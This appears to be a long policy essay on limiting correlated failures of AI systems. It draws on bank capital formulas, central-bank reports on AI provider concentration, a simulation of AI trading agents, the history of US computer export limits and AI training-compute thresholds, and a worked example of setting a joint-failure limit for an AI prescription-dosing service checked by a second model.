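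$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j$$

Model $j$ answers wrongly if its score falls below a threshold. All the models share $U$, which works like the economy in the Basel formula, while $\xi_j$ is specific to model $j$. The equation is the same as the bank regulators', except that $U$ takes a new value for each question, whereas the economy takes a new value each year. The language-model version therefore describes many models failing on the same question, rather than many failures at the same time.

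Turkmen and colleagues used it to find out how much a vote can achieve when the answer is yes or no and every pair of models has the same correlation. As with separately written programs, adding more models does not help on a question that most of them get wrong. If each model errs on a share $e$ of questions, even an unlimited number of models combined in the best possible way will still be wrong on

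$$N\!\left(\frac{G(e)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

For models that each err on 20% of questions, this floor is 4.3% at a correlation of 0.24 and 11.7% at 0.5. A developer could use the floor to decide when to stop paying for more models. In tests on two sets of exam-style questions and one set of film reviews, Turkmen and colleagues also found that choosing each model for the new information it added worked better than choosing the most accurate models.

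The formula is less reliable when errors are rare. For models that each err on 1% of questions, a correlation of 0.24 implies a floor of about one in a million, but that figure depends on the far end of the bell curve. It could be too low, since a statistical model based on the pairwise correlations among Chen's 67 models predicted fewer than half of the cases in which all of them failed. As with bank capital, the number would need a generous margin or direct evidence to support it.

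The bank version may be more useful for AI fleets. Suppose 1,000 deployments each fail on 1% of days, with the same 19.3% correlation between their hidden scores. Based on the earlier table, about 140 will be down on the worst day in a thousand, which comes roughly once every three years. A regulator could set a limit by specifying a share of the fleet and how often more than that share may fail. Someone would still have to estimate the correlation, and a fleet that had never had many failures on the same day would provide little evidence for doing so.

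### What central banks measure

Financial regulators are worried that banks will depend on the same few AI companies. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, named concentration among suppliers of models and computing infrastructure as a possible systemic risk. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, reached similar conclusions, according to *The AI Resilience Gap*. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* reports that a group of industry figures convened by the Bank has also discussed how provider concentration could affect market stability.

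A report by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, examines how AI might create systemic risk and what regulators and supervisors could do about it (ESRB, 2025). SUERF's *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a shorter version by the same researchers, acknowledges that AI's longer-term effect on the economy remains uncertain.

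In November 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) warned in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that heavy reliance on a small cluster of outside providers was adding to operational risk. The same issue includes a longer study, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study found that institutions could share a risk even when they used AI for different tasks. One bank might use a provider's model to score loans and another to detect fraud, and both would suffer if the provider failed.

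The available numbers mostly describe how many firms use AI.

- About three quarters of British financial firms were already using AI in a survey published in November 2024, and roughly a sixth of the uses involved large general-purpose models.
- Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).
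- About 20% of all EU businesses with enough staff to be surveyed used some form of AI in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points in a year.

These figures don't measure how many banks would stop work if one provider failed, or how often two banks' systems misjudge the same borrower. The ECB study called for better data, stronger oversight of critical providers and changes to market safeguards. EconoTimes lists no numerical limit among the proposals, and one would be hard to set from adoption figures alone.

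### Limits that firms set for themselves

British rules require a financial firm to identify its important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, a numerical limit on the disruption it could accept. For example, a bank might decide that customers could go without card payments for no more than a few hours. The firm must then show that it could stay within each limit in severe but plausible circumstances. *The AI Resilience Gap* explains that the rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology a service depends on.

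Each firm's tolerance covers only its own service. If thirty banks each set a limit of four hours and the model provider they share went down for three, none would breach its limit, even though most of the country's card payments might have stopped at the same time. The nuclear limits have the same gap, because each applies to a single plant.

A time limit also misses AI that keeps running but gives bad answers. *The AI Resilience Gap* gives the example of a model that scores loan applications while the bank moves into a new group of customers. The model still replies on time, so every measure of availability looks normal, but its scores become steadily less accurate. The bank would need to set a second tolerance in advance, for how many wrong decisions the model could make before the bank treated the service as having failed.

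Britain oversees shared providers through its regime for critical third parties. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators published the rules for designated suppliers in November 2024. By July 2026, commentators expected large AI and cloud companies to be among those designated. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, sets up a comparable system. Designation gives regulators direct oversight of a supplier but doesn't limit how many banks may use that supplier.

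### Stress tests

Instead of setting a fixed limit, a regulator can use a stress test, in which it describes a bad event and each firm works out whether it would survive. The Basel rules already require banks to run such tests on their loans alongside the capital formula. A stress test needs no estimate of correlation, because the regulator specifies what fails together in the scenario. Regulators can also write a new scenario each year, which is easier than recalibrating a formula when AI models change every few months.

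British MPs have called for AI stress tests of the financial system by the end of 2026. In May 2026, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement on advanced AI and cyberattacks, which reinforced existing expectations about overseeing suppliers and recovering from attacks.

A test of AI suppliers would have to include many banks at once, because a bank testing alone could not discover that its backup supplier would be overloaded if other banks switched too. Suppose ten banks each send 100,000 requests an hour to an AI provider. Eight use provider A and two use provider B, which can handle 400,000 requests an hour. Each of A's customers plans to switch to B in an emergency. Each plan works when tested separately, because B has room for another 200,000 requests an hour. But if A fails, all eight banks switch together and send B an extra 800,000.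 The same problem arises when many driverless cars need remote help at once and have to queue for it.

In at least one scenario, every system should keep running but give wrong answers. For example, the regulator could ask each bank how much it would lose if all models from one provider underestimated the risk of the same type of borrower for three months. The banks would have to find out how many loans each model had influenced, which many may not know.

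A stress test still requires someone to put a number on how long an outage a bank must survive and how large a loss it may suffer. The result also depends heavily on the scenario, as a simulation of AI-run investment accounts shows.

### A simulation of automated wealth management

Kohli's October 2026 paper simulates a stock market in which AI agents manage money for many clients. Each agent uses a model from one of a few providers to judge which shares will do well, then runs an automatic risk check and trades. Half the agents reduce their holdings when the market becomes more volatile, and 30% halve theirs after a client has lost 15%. The agents' trades move prices, which can set off further selling. The underlying price movements come from the actual returns of 20 companies.

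The main measure is how far the agents' own trading pushes the market down over five days, in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These losses were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with older automated advisers that had identical views but reviewed each client only once a month, on different days.

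Kohli wanted to know whether the cause was reliance on a few models or automatic selling at the same time. At consumer provider shares from September 2026, when one company had 80.5% of chatbot use, the agents' opinions were equivalent to those of only about two independent investors. Yet dividing use equally among ten providers changed the worst-case fall by only 0.2%, well within the margin of error. Shared opinions mostly moved money from one stock to another. The whole market fell only when the agents sold everything together, which their risk rules made them do whichever model they used.

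Changing the rules worked much better. Setting agents to react at different levels of volatility cut the worst-case fall by 52%, and spreading each trade over five days cut it by 24%. Combining both changes with a brake on the agents' total trading on extreme days cut it by 63%, with no measurable cost to clients. Adding random noise to each agent's opinions made the fall up to 12% larger and cost clients money through extra trading. Forcing systems to differ can be useless or harmful if they differ in the wrong respect.

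Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, on top of a fall of about 40%. In 2008 they made the low slightly shallower, because they sold early and had started buying again before the bottom. A regulator who chose 2008 as the stress scenario would have passed agents that failed badly in the 2020 replay.

The simulated agents follow simple rules and are not language models. The market contains only 20 large companies and leaves out traders who would try to profit from the agents' forced selling, whose trades could soften the falls or make them worse. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of a real crash. The finding about causes is more reliable, because the combined measures reduced the worst falls by 59% to 70% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions.

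### An index that could carry a limit

Kohli proposes a fragility index that a supervisor could calculate without seeing any client's account:

$$\text{FI} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{Y\,\sigma\,\sqrt{s}}{1-\kappa}$$

Here $s$ is how much the agents' combined daily trading varies, as a fraction of the market's usual volume, $\sigma$ is the market's daily volatility, and $Y$ is how strongly trading moves prices. The feedback term, $\kappa$, measures how strongly selling leads to more selling. The index doubles if $s$ quadruples or if $\kappa$ rises from 0 to 0.5.

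To test the index, Kohli generated 240 simulated markets with widely different settings, measured each for two and a half years and forecast its worst falls over the next two and a half. On markets held back for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in these falls. The agents' share of the market explained 23%, the similarity of their views 12% and the concentration of providers none. The index did equally well without its feedback term.

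A supervisor could limit the harm directly by setting a ceiling on the forecast fall. But the forecasts missed by an average of 0.39 percentage points, when the typical fall was only 0.87%, so a ceiling of 1% would pass many markets that later exceeded it unless the supervisor left a large margin. The index also needs data on the agents' total trading across all companies, which nobody yet collects at scale. Its link to actual losses comes from the simulation, so supervisors would have to recalibrate it once they had real data.

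### Capping one model's market share

A cap on market share is a proxy threshold, and these results strongly suggest that it is a poor one for preventing market-wide selling. A regulator could force the largest provider to shrink from 80% to 10% of the market and leave the risk of such selling almost unchanged.

The cap does help when one provider goes wrong. Kohli gave the agents a falsely pessimistic view of the market for five days and measured how far prices fell.

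| Agents receiving the false view | Largest fall in the market |
|---|---|
| Customers of a provider with 80% of agents | 1.05% |
| Customers of a provider with 40% | 0.67% |
| Customers of a provider with 10% | 0.19% |
| All agents | About 1.2% |

A cap of 40% would cut the damage from a fault at the largest provider by about a third. Smaller providers also mean more providers, each with its own faults. If every provider had such a fault once in ten years, a market with ten equal providers would have one a year on average. That may still be better, since a market can absorb ten small shocks more easily than one large one. Dividing the market among ten providers did not help when they all made the same error. Nagaraj and Lee's recommendation to limit dependence on one model is therefore sound for faults in that model, but it does not address errors that different models share.

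A regulator would also have to decide what to count. The 80.5% figure is one company's share of chatbot use, but among businesses paying for direct access to models, the largest provider had 40% of spending in late 2025. Both figures could omit products that run on the same underlying model under different names.

### What insurers can limit

Insurers face both concentration risk and correlation risk, the two risks in the November 2026 report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen. Insurers can reduce concentration risk by asking customers which providers they use. But a list of suppliers would not reveal correlation risk, where separate systems make similar bad decisions.

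The money an insurer needs for a bad year depends heavily on how correlated its claims are. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a £1 million claim in a year. It expects to pay £10 million a year. In a one-in-a-thousand year it would need £21 million if the claims were independent, and £176 million at the correlation that Basel uses for large financial firms. If every customer relied on the same model, and all the claims came from a bad update that happened once in a hundred years, the insurer would need £1 billion. The insurer would then also have a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, so the riskiest of the three sets of policies would usually have the fewest past claims.

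An insurer that cannot estimate the correlation can still limit its exposure. With £100 million available for claims, it could sell no more than 100 such policies to customers of any one provider. It could then pay out if all of those customers claimed at once, provided it had no other claims that year. The insurer can set this cap from the loss it can bear, without estimating how often the provider fails. However, the cap covers only concentration risk. To price correlation risk, the insurer would need to measure how often different providers' systems make the same costly mistake.

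## Limits on computing power and how they went out of date

Governments have limited computing power for more than thirty years, first in the computers that companies could export and now in the training of AI models. Both kinds of rule use a proxy threshold, which measures computing power in place of military usefulness or the danger of an AI model. Although these rules do not limit correlated failure, they matter to anyone setting such a limit because officials had to put a number on a fast-changing technology, and the records show how quickly each number went out of date.

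### Export limits on fast computers

The United States required a licence to export powerful computers because foreign governments could use them to design weapons or break codes. From August 1991 it rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, calculated from the hardware's specifications. The limit was 195 MTOPS in 1992 and 1,500 in 1994, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

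In January 1996 the government divided countries into four tiers. Close allies could buy computers without a licence, and countries such as Iran and Libya could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument was about the third tier, which included China, Russia and India. Civilian customers there could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military customers up to 2,000. The government raised the civilian limit five times in two and a half years, and from August 2000 it applied the same limit to military customers.

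| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Ordinary machines of the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Desktop PC: about 1,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Fastest mass-market chip that summer: 3,000 to 4,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Four-chip computer due that autumn: 24,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Eight-chip computer due early that year: 26,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Popular 32-chip server: 190,000 |

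Between 1992 and 2002 the export limit rose almost a thousandfold, doubling about once a year. By 2004 a new desktop PC was rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit. The desktop figure comes from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*, and the figures for 2000 and early 2001 come from *Export Controls* (2000) by GAO, Congress's audit office.

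Officials based these limits largely on what manufacturers were about to sell. They set the August 2000 limit just above the 26,000 MTOPS expected from the next eight-chip computers. The law required the president to consider every military use of computers up to the new limit, but GAO found that the president's report covered only 22 of 172 known uses. GAO had already criticised the evidence for the 1996 limits in *Export Controls* (1998), and it again asked for better analysis in *Export Controls* (2002), after the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS.

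In its defence, the administration argued that nobody could control chips that sold in the hundreds of thousands each month. That is a good reason to stop requiring licences for them, but not evidence that the computers were harmless.

### Why the measure itself failed

Raising the limit could not solve the problem of clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers linked to work as one. By May 1999, when the civilian limit was still 7,000 MTOPS, engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The rules rated each machine separately, so a customer could buy the parts of a cluster without a licence. GAO concluded that this made the controls ineffective.

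MTOPS also stopped ranking computers correctly. Ordinary chips had gained circuits that used short numbers to process sound and video. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), counting these circuits' operations overstated the chips' scientific ability by up to a factor of two. The formula arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which process long lists of numbers at once and which the government most wanted to control. Some calculations required manufacturers' confidential data, and experts disagreed about the results even with that data.

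In April 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a rating in "weighted teraflops":

$$\text{rating} = \sum_i W_i R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is processor $i$'s top speed, in trillions of operations per second on 64-bit numbers. The weight $W_i$ is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The limit was 0.75.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) calculates ratings for several machines. One is a Cray supercomputer in which a special network joins ordinary processors that each perform 0.0052 trillion operations per second. With 1,024 processors, its rating is 0.3 × 0.0052 × 1,024, or about 1.6, more than twice the limit. Another is a cluster of four-processor servers linked by Ethernet, a standard office network. The guide gives the cluster the rating of a single server, 0.006, however many servers it contains. A cluster of 256 such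 servers would have as many processors as the Cray, but its rating would be less than a hundredth of the limit.

The new formula therefore improved the ranking but kept the loophole. The bureau knew it could not control clusters of ordinary parts, since some in China were already among the world's 500 fastest computers. The new limit also went out of date, and the government raised it in 2012 (Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2012) and again in 2016 (Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2016).

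While rewriting the rules in 2006, the bureau noticed that a section on licence processing still contained a limit of 500 MTOPS from the 1990s. Officials had raised the main limit several times but repeatedly overlooked this one.

### Limits on training AI models

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above $10^{25}$ training operations. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government above a threshold ten times higher, $10^{26}$. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use the same threshold. Both laws apply their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

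In September 2024 no public model had reached $10^{26}$, according to SecurityWeek's *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?*, though the European line already covered some models in use. By 2026, Hacker and colleagues wrote that many language models on the market were above the European line. An exact count for either line is hard to get, because regulators rely on developers' own figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical method in use in the EU, the United States or Britain for checking those figures or confirming that developers had disclosed every relevant training run.

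Ansari also reports that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in 20 months, which is the size of the gap between the European and American thresholds. If the largest training run in September 2024 was just below $10^{26}$ and the trend continued, the largest in December 2026 would be more than 20 times the American threshold and more than 200 times the European one.

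The European threshold was still $10^{25}$ operations in September 2026, but it is being considered for revision. Ansari describes one proposal to raise it to $10^{26}$ and add regular reviews. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the rules should cover ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about $10^{24}$ operations, far below the threshold. The paper points out that the European Commission can designate a model for its capabilities or impact, regardless of how much computing power its training used.

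Proposals for international agreements differ even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which name a level above which training would be illegal. Those levels range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations, a thousandfold difference. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training at the level where European law only starts to require risk assessments. The levels differ partly because the proposals have different aims, but nobody has evidence that shows where the danger begins.

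### How limits age

When technology advances past a fixed limit, the rule covers more systems than intended. In 1999 the US government expected hundreds of thousands of small and medium-sized businesses to buy computers above the old export limits. Officials who keep such a limit spend their time on ordinary products and have less time for unusual ones.

A limit can also miss systems it ought to cover, because the computing power used in training stops tracking the risk. Better algorithms produce the same ability from less training. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger model's outputs, can have a similar effect. A model can also use more computing power after training, by reasoning for longer or trying many answers. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability requiring $10^{26}$ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require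 only $10^{24}$, a tenth of the European limit, in one that makes repeated attempts. None of the training thresholds Ansari compares counts the computing power used when a model runs.

A limit on training computation can go out of date in two ways that need opposite corrections. Suppose the largest training runs double every six months, while better algorithms halve the training needed for a given ability every year. After two years, the limit would need to be 16 times higher to cover the same number of leading models, but four times lower to cover the same ability. Raising the European threshold to $10^{26}$ operations would reduce the Commission's work, but it would also remove the presumption of systemic risk for a model trained on $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, however capable better algorithms had made it.

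Companies can also redesign their products to stay below a limit. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using more computing power when the model runs. A developer might use any of these to save money, so a regulator can rarely tell from a single case whether the developer meant to evade the limit. Several training runs that all stopped just below the limit would be more suspicious. Computer buyers had a simpler technique. A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 1999 that customers in China were linking lower-rated machines to get more computing power.

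A limit can instead move with the most advanced systems, but it then stops covering older ones whose risk has not changed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the $10^{26}$ limit as one that should rise over time so that it affects only a few systems. The AI Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities" also moves, because it covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Suppose a leading model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. If much better models exist two years later, the old one would fall outside the definition even though it could still give the same help.

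The best argument for lifting controls on older systems is that controlling one achieves little when many others can do the same job. That may be true, but regulators should check it for each danger. When the US government raised the export limit from 20,000 to 28,000 MTOPS, it lifted controls on the range of machines that engineers had used to run 47 of the 172 known military applications. Those applications had not become less dangerous, and the president's report did not assess what would happen if China or Russia ran them.

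### Ways to keep a limit current

Regulators can update a limit in several ways, which differ in how fast they work, how well companies can predict the result, and when lobbyists can influence it.

| Method | Speed | Legal certainty | Openness to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | No faster than the schedule | High between reviews | Concentrated before each review |
| Power delegated to officials | Fast, unless a waiting period applies | Lower, as officials can act at any time | Continuous and less public |
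| Automatic index | Immediate | High if the data are public | Mostly when choosing the formula |
| Expiry date | Forces a decision by a set date | Low as the date approaches | High, since opponents only need delay |
| Several criteria together | Reduces the need for updates | Lower where criteria need judgement | Moves to decisions about individual cases |

A scheduled review worked reasonably well for the second tier of countries. In August 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration raised their limit to 20,000 MTOPS in *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) and announced that a review in six months would probably raise it to between 32,000 and 36,000. The next limit was 33,000. Manufacturers could plan for the change, although they had lobbied for months before the 1999 revision.

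Delegated power is faster only if officials can use it without a long wait. The US president could raise export limits without a new law, but a 1997 Act imposed a 180-day delay on raising one of them, the level above which exporters had to notify the government before selling to the third tier. In August 2000 the president sent Congress a report on raising that level from 12,500 to 28,000 MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006) lists the change as taking effect on 26 February 2001. By then the president had announced a further rise to 85,000, and Congress had shortened the delay to 60 days. The 85,000 level took effect on 20 March, so the 28,000 level lasted 22 days.

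The delay also had a benefit, because the president had to justify each change in writing and GAO could check those reports. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold by a delegated act, without passing a new law, but the Act provides no formula. Al Ramiah and colleagues would give the job to a panel of experts with a broad set of capability tests. If a new model reached an old score with less training, the panel could lower the threshold. They would not use the tests as the limit itself, because tests cannot find dangers that nobody has thought of.

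An automatic index would save officials from deciding on each new limit. The White House wanted to tie export limits to the chips that manufacturers sold in large numbers, but the Defense Department rejected automatic indexing in 1999. Its caution was sensible, because an index based on sales would have freed a computer from the limits as soon as it became popular, regardless of its military uses. Automatic updates also continue after the underlying measure has failed. If the government had indexed the limit in MTOPS, it would have kept updating the limit even after that rating stopped ranking computers correctly.

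An expiry date puts pressure on lawmakers to reconsider a rule only if the government would really let the rule lapse. The Act behind the export rules expired in August 1994, but the president continued the controls under emergency powers. He renewed that authority each year and was still doing so when the limits rose in 1999.

A rule with several criteria can cover models that meet any of them or only models that meet all of them. If any one is enough, a developer who stays below one threshold may still cross another. The AI Act uses "any", which is why the Commission could designate ESM3. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, used "all", so it would have covered only models that exceeded $10^{26}$ operations and cost at least $100 million to train. Requiring all the criteria spares small developers, but it gives companies more ways to avoid the rule, because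 getting below either threshold is enough.

Sometimes the measure needs replacing as well as the number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that lawmakers provide for replacing both from the start. The 1997 Act did not, because it named the old computer rating, MTOPS. In January 2001 President Clinton said there was no longer a meaningful standard for controlling computer exports, but he kept the controls because the Act required them. MTOPS remained in use for another five years.

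### The case for a crude first filter

A crude threshold is easier to defend if crossing it leads to a closer look instead of a ban. Developers can estimate the computing power for a training run before it starts, when there is no model to test yet. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, told SecurityWeek that the number of operations was "sort of the best thing we have". Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047, defended the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations as a way to exempt models that existing evidence showed could not cause critical harm.

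The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected that a model of that size might be needed to cure cancer. This is a strong argument against banning such models but a weak one against testing them, unless the tests are very slow or expensive. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit laboratory, made the more serious objection that no clear scientific evidence supported using computing power as a proxy for risk. If computing power is only weakly linked to risk, dangerous models can fall below the limit and nobody examines them.

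Suppose developers release 500 models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and a computing-power threshold selects 30 for close examination. If nine of the ten are among the 30, the regulator avoids 94% of the work and misses one dangerous model. If better algorithms later allow more dangerous models to fall below the threshold, so that it catches only five, it could still select 30 models, and the regulator's workload would not reveal the change. Closely examining a random 20 of the other 470 would have only about a one-in-five chance of finding any of the five missed models. A cheap capability test on every model would be a better check on the threshold, provided the test could detect the danger.

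*Beyond Training* treats training thresholds as a useful first screen that needs other rules alongside it. Computing power is a particularly poor screen for fleet-wide failure, which depends on how many people and businesses use a model. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told SecurityWeek that widely used products could do harm without triggering California's proposed scrutiny. The number of users would be a better first screen for that risk, and the EU's Digital Services Act already uses it for online platforms.

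### Which kinds of ageing affect a correlation limit

A limit on the joint failure rate is less likely than a limit on computing power to go out of date as algorithms improve, because it measures the harm itself. If a model and its checker both approve a wrong dose, the harm is the same however much training either model needed. However, rules that require two suppliers or cap one model's market share are proxies, and would go out of date like the training thresholds. For example, two suppliers might be independent when a hospital signs its contracts, but a year later one might start distilling its model from the other's.

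Technical progress would affect a joint failure limit mainly through growth in use. Suppose a regulator accepts one joint failure in 100,000 cases when a service handles a million cases a year, which allows ten harmful errors a year. If the service grows to 100 million cases a year, the same rate allows 1,000. The regulator could tie the rate to the number of cases to keep the total at ten, but the new rate would be one in 10 million, and confirming it would take about 30 million test cases without a joint failure. A limit on how many driverless cars may block a district at once would go out of date more slowly, because it depends on how fast crews can clear the streets.

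Developers who know the test cases could also correct the shared errors on those cases and leave similar ones elsewhere. The regulator would therefore need new cases for each test, which it would need anyway as models improve and stop making errors on the old ones. Testing each service separately would repeat the export rules' mistake with clusters, because a hundred services could each pass while all of them relied on one model.

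A relative limit would be especially risky. If a regulator required a pair of models to do no worse than the typical pair, the standard would loosen whenever models across the market became more alike. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models already share more of their wrong answers. A fixed limit based on the harm people can accept would not loosen this way.

The evidence for a correlation limit will usually go out of date before the limit does. The American nuclear regulator's 1993 software policy lasted thirty years partly because it needed no failure rate. A correlation limit does need a failure rate, and suppliers may update the tested systems within months. An expiry date would therefore be more useful on a test result than on the rule. Approval could lapse whenever either of the tested systems changed. The developer would have a strong reason to retest, because a lapse would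 stop its service while the rule stayed in force for all the others.

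## Setting a limit for one AI service, worked through

The service and numbers in this example are invented. Hospitals send the service 10 million prescriptions a year. A language model, the main model, works out each dose, and a second model, the checker, works it out separately. The hospital gives the medicine if the two doses match, and a pharmacist decides if they differ. A model fails when its dose could seriously injure or kill the patient.

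The regulator has decided that the country can tolerate 100 uncaught errors a year. It counts every prescription on which both models fail as an uncaught error. This is slightly strict, because the two wrong doses may differ enough for the prescription to be sent to a pharmacist.

### From tolerable harm to a failure rate

Dividing the tolerable harm by the number of decisions gives the limit on the joint failure rate:

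$$q_{\max} = \frac{100}{10{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

If both models fail on the same share of cases, $p$, the highest coincidence ratio and failure correlation follow from that limit:

$$R_{\max} = \frac{q_{\max}}{p^2}, \qquad \rho_{\max} = \frac{q_{\max}-p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

| Each model fails on | Uncaught errors a year if independent | Highest coincidence ratio | Highest failure correlation |
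|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 160 | 0.63 | −0.0015 |
| 0.2% | 40 | 2.5 | 0.003 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 0.009 |
| 0.05% | 2.5 | 40 | 0.02 |

Suppose the regulator wrote the ratio of 2.5 into its rules as a maximum when each model failed on 0.2% of cases. The developer then reduces each model's failure rate to 0.1%, and the ratio rises to 8. The service now makes 80 uncaught errors a year, which is within the tolerable harm, but it breaks the rule. A competitor whose models each fail on 0.4% of cases, with a ratio of 2.5, would comply while making 400 uncaught errors a year.

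A fixed correlation limit of 0.003 has the same fault. It would allow a pair of models that each have a 0.4% error rate and together make about 280 uncaught errors a year. It would reject a pair with 0.1% error rates and a correlation of 0.008, which makes only 90. The regulator should therefore set a fixed limit on harm, which doesn't require estimating how often independent models would fail together, and let the other two figures vary with the models' accuracy.

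A correlation of 0.003 is very low. At 0.1, two models that each failed on 0.2% of cases would make about 2,000 uncaught errors a year, twenty times the limit. They would meet the limit at that correlation only if each failed on no more than about 1 case in 10,000. The main model makes 20,000 serious errors a year, so the checker has to catch 199 of every 200. A developer who cannot find a pair of models that meets the limit would need another safeguard, such as a conventional program that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum.

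### Where the 100 could come from

No calculation can show that 100 errors a year is the right number, but regulators of other dangers have had to choose similar limits. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out its reasoning in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which describes three kinds of criterion. An equity criterion gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, a utility criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents, and a technology criterion requires the best available controls. HSE combines all three, and its inspectors still use this approach, according to HSE's web page about the document, updated in July 2024.

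For a member of the public, HSE treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those figures, people may tolerate the risk for the benefits, but only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. HSE stresses that these are guidelines.

Suppose one in ten uncaught dosing errors is fatal, so the service causes ten deaths a year. A patient with five prescriptions a year then has a 1 in 200,000 annual chance of dying from a dosing error, which is in the middle range. A patient with 100 prescriptions a year has a 1 in 10,000 chance, which is at HSE's limit. The national total of 100 errors would not protect the sickest patients, so the regulator would need to check their risk separately.

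HSE's approach would also require the developer to keep improving after meeting the limit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, advised inspectors of major chemical sites on how much a company should spend on safety. It valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. A company had to pay for a safety measure unless the cost was "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, and the guidance mentioned a suggestion that the threshold could be as high as ten times the benefit. If a better checker would save five lives a year, the benefit would be £8.25 million a year, so a developer already within the limit would still have to buy it at £8 million a year.

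### A hundred errors at once

An annual average doesn't show when many errors happen at once, as with the driverless cars. A service that makes about 100 uncaught errors every year has the same average as one that makes none in most years but, once in ten years, has a bad update that causes 1,000 in a day.

HSE considers the risk of an accident that could kill 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived near several industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements.

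The number therefore comes from a political decision about one place. HSE warns that it may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium. An accident exactly at the limit adds 0.01 deaths a year on average, while the invented service causes ten. An AI regulator could not reuse the number, but it could copy the process, in which elected politicians considered a specific risk in public.

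To judge accidents of other sizes, a regulator has to extend that single point into a line. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual formula, in which accidents that kill at least $n$ people may happen no more often than

$$\frac{C}{n^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, so large accidents get no extra weight. With $\alpha = 2$, it must be a hundred times rarer. If we start from HSE's point, the limit for 500 deaths would be 1 in 50,000 a year with $\alpha = 1$ and 1 in 500,000 a year with $\alpha = 2$.

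HSE's guidance is inconsistent about which to use. The withdrawn document used $\alpha = 1$ and told inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths, because research had questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight. But HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes a principle that decisions about safety spending should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

The best reason to treat 100 errors at once as worse than 100 spread out is that they may do more damage. If 100 patients received an overdose on the same morning, hospitals could run out of intensive care beds or antidotes, and some patients would die who could otherwise have been saved. This is a reason to count those extra deaths, but it doesn't require giving simultaneous errors extra weight as well.

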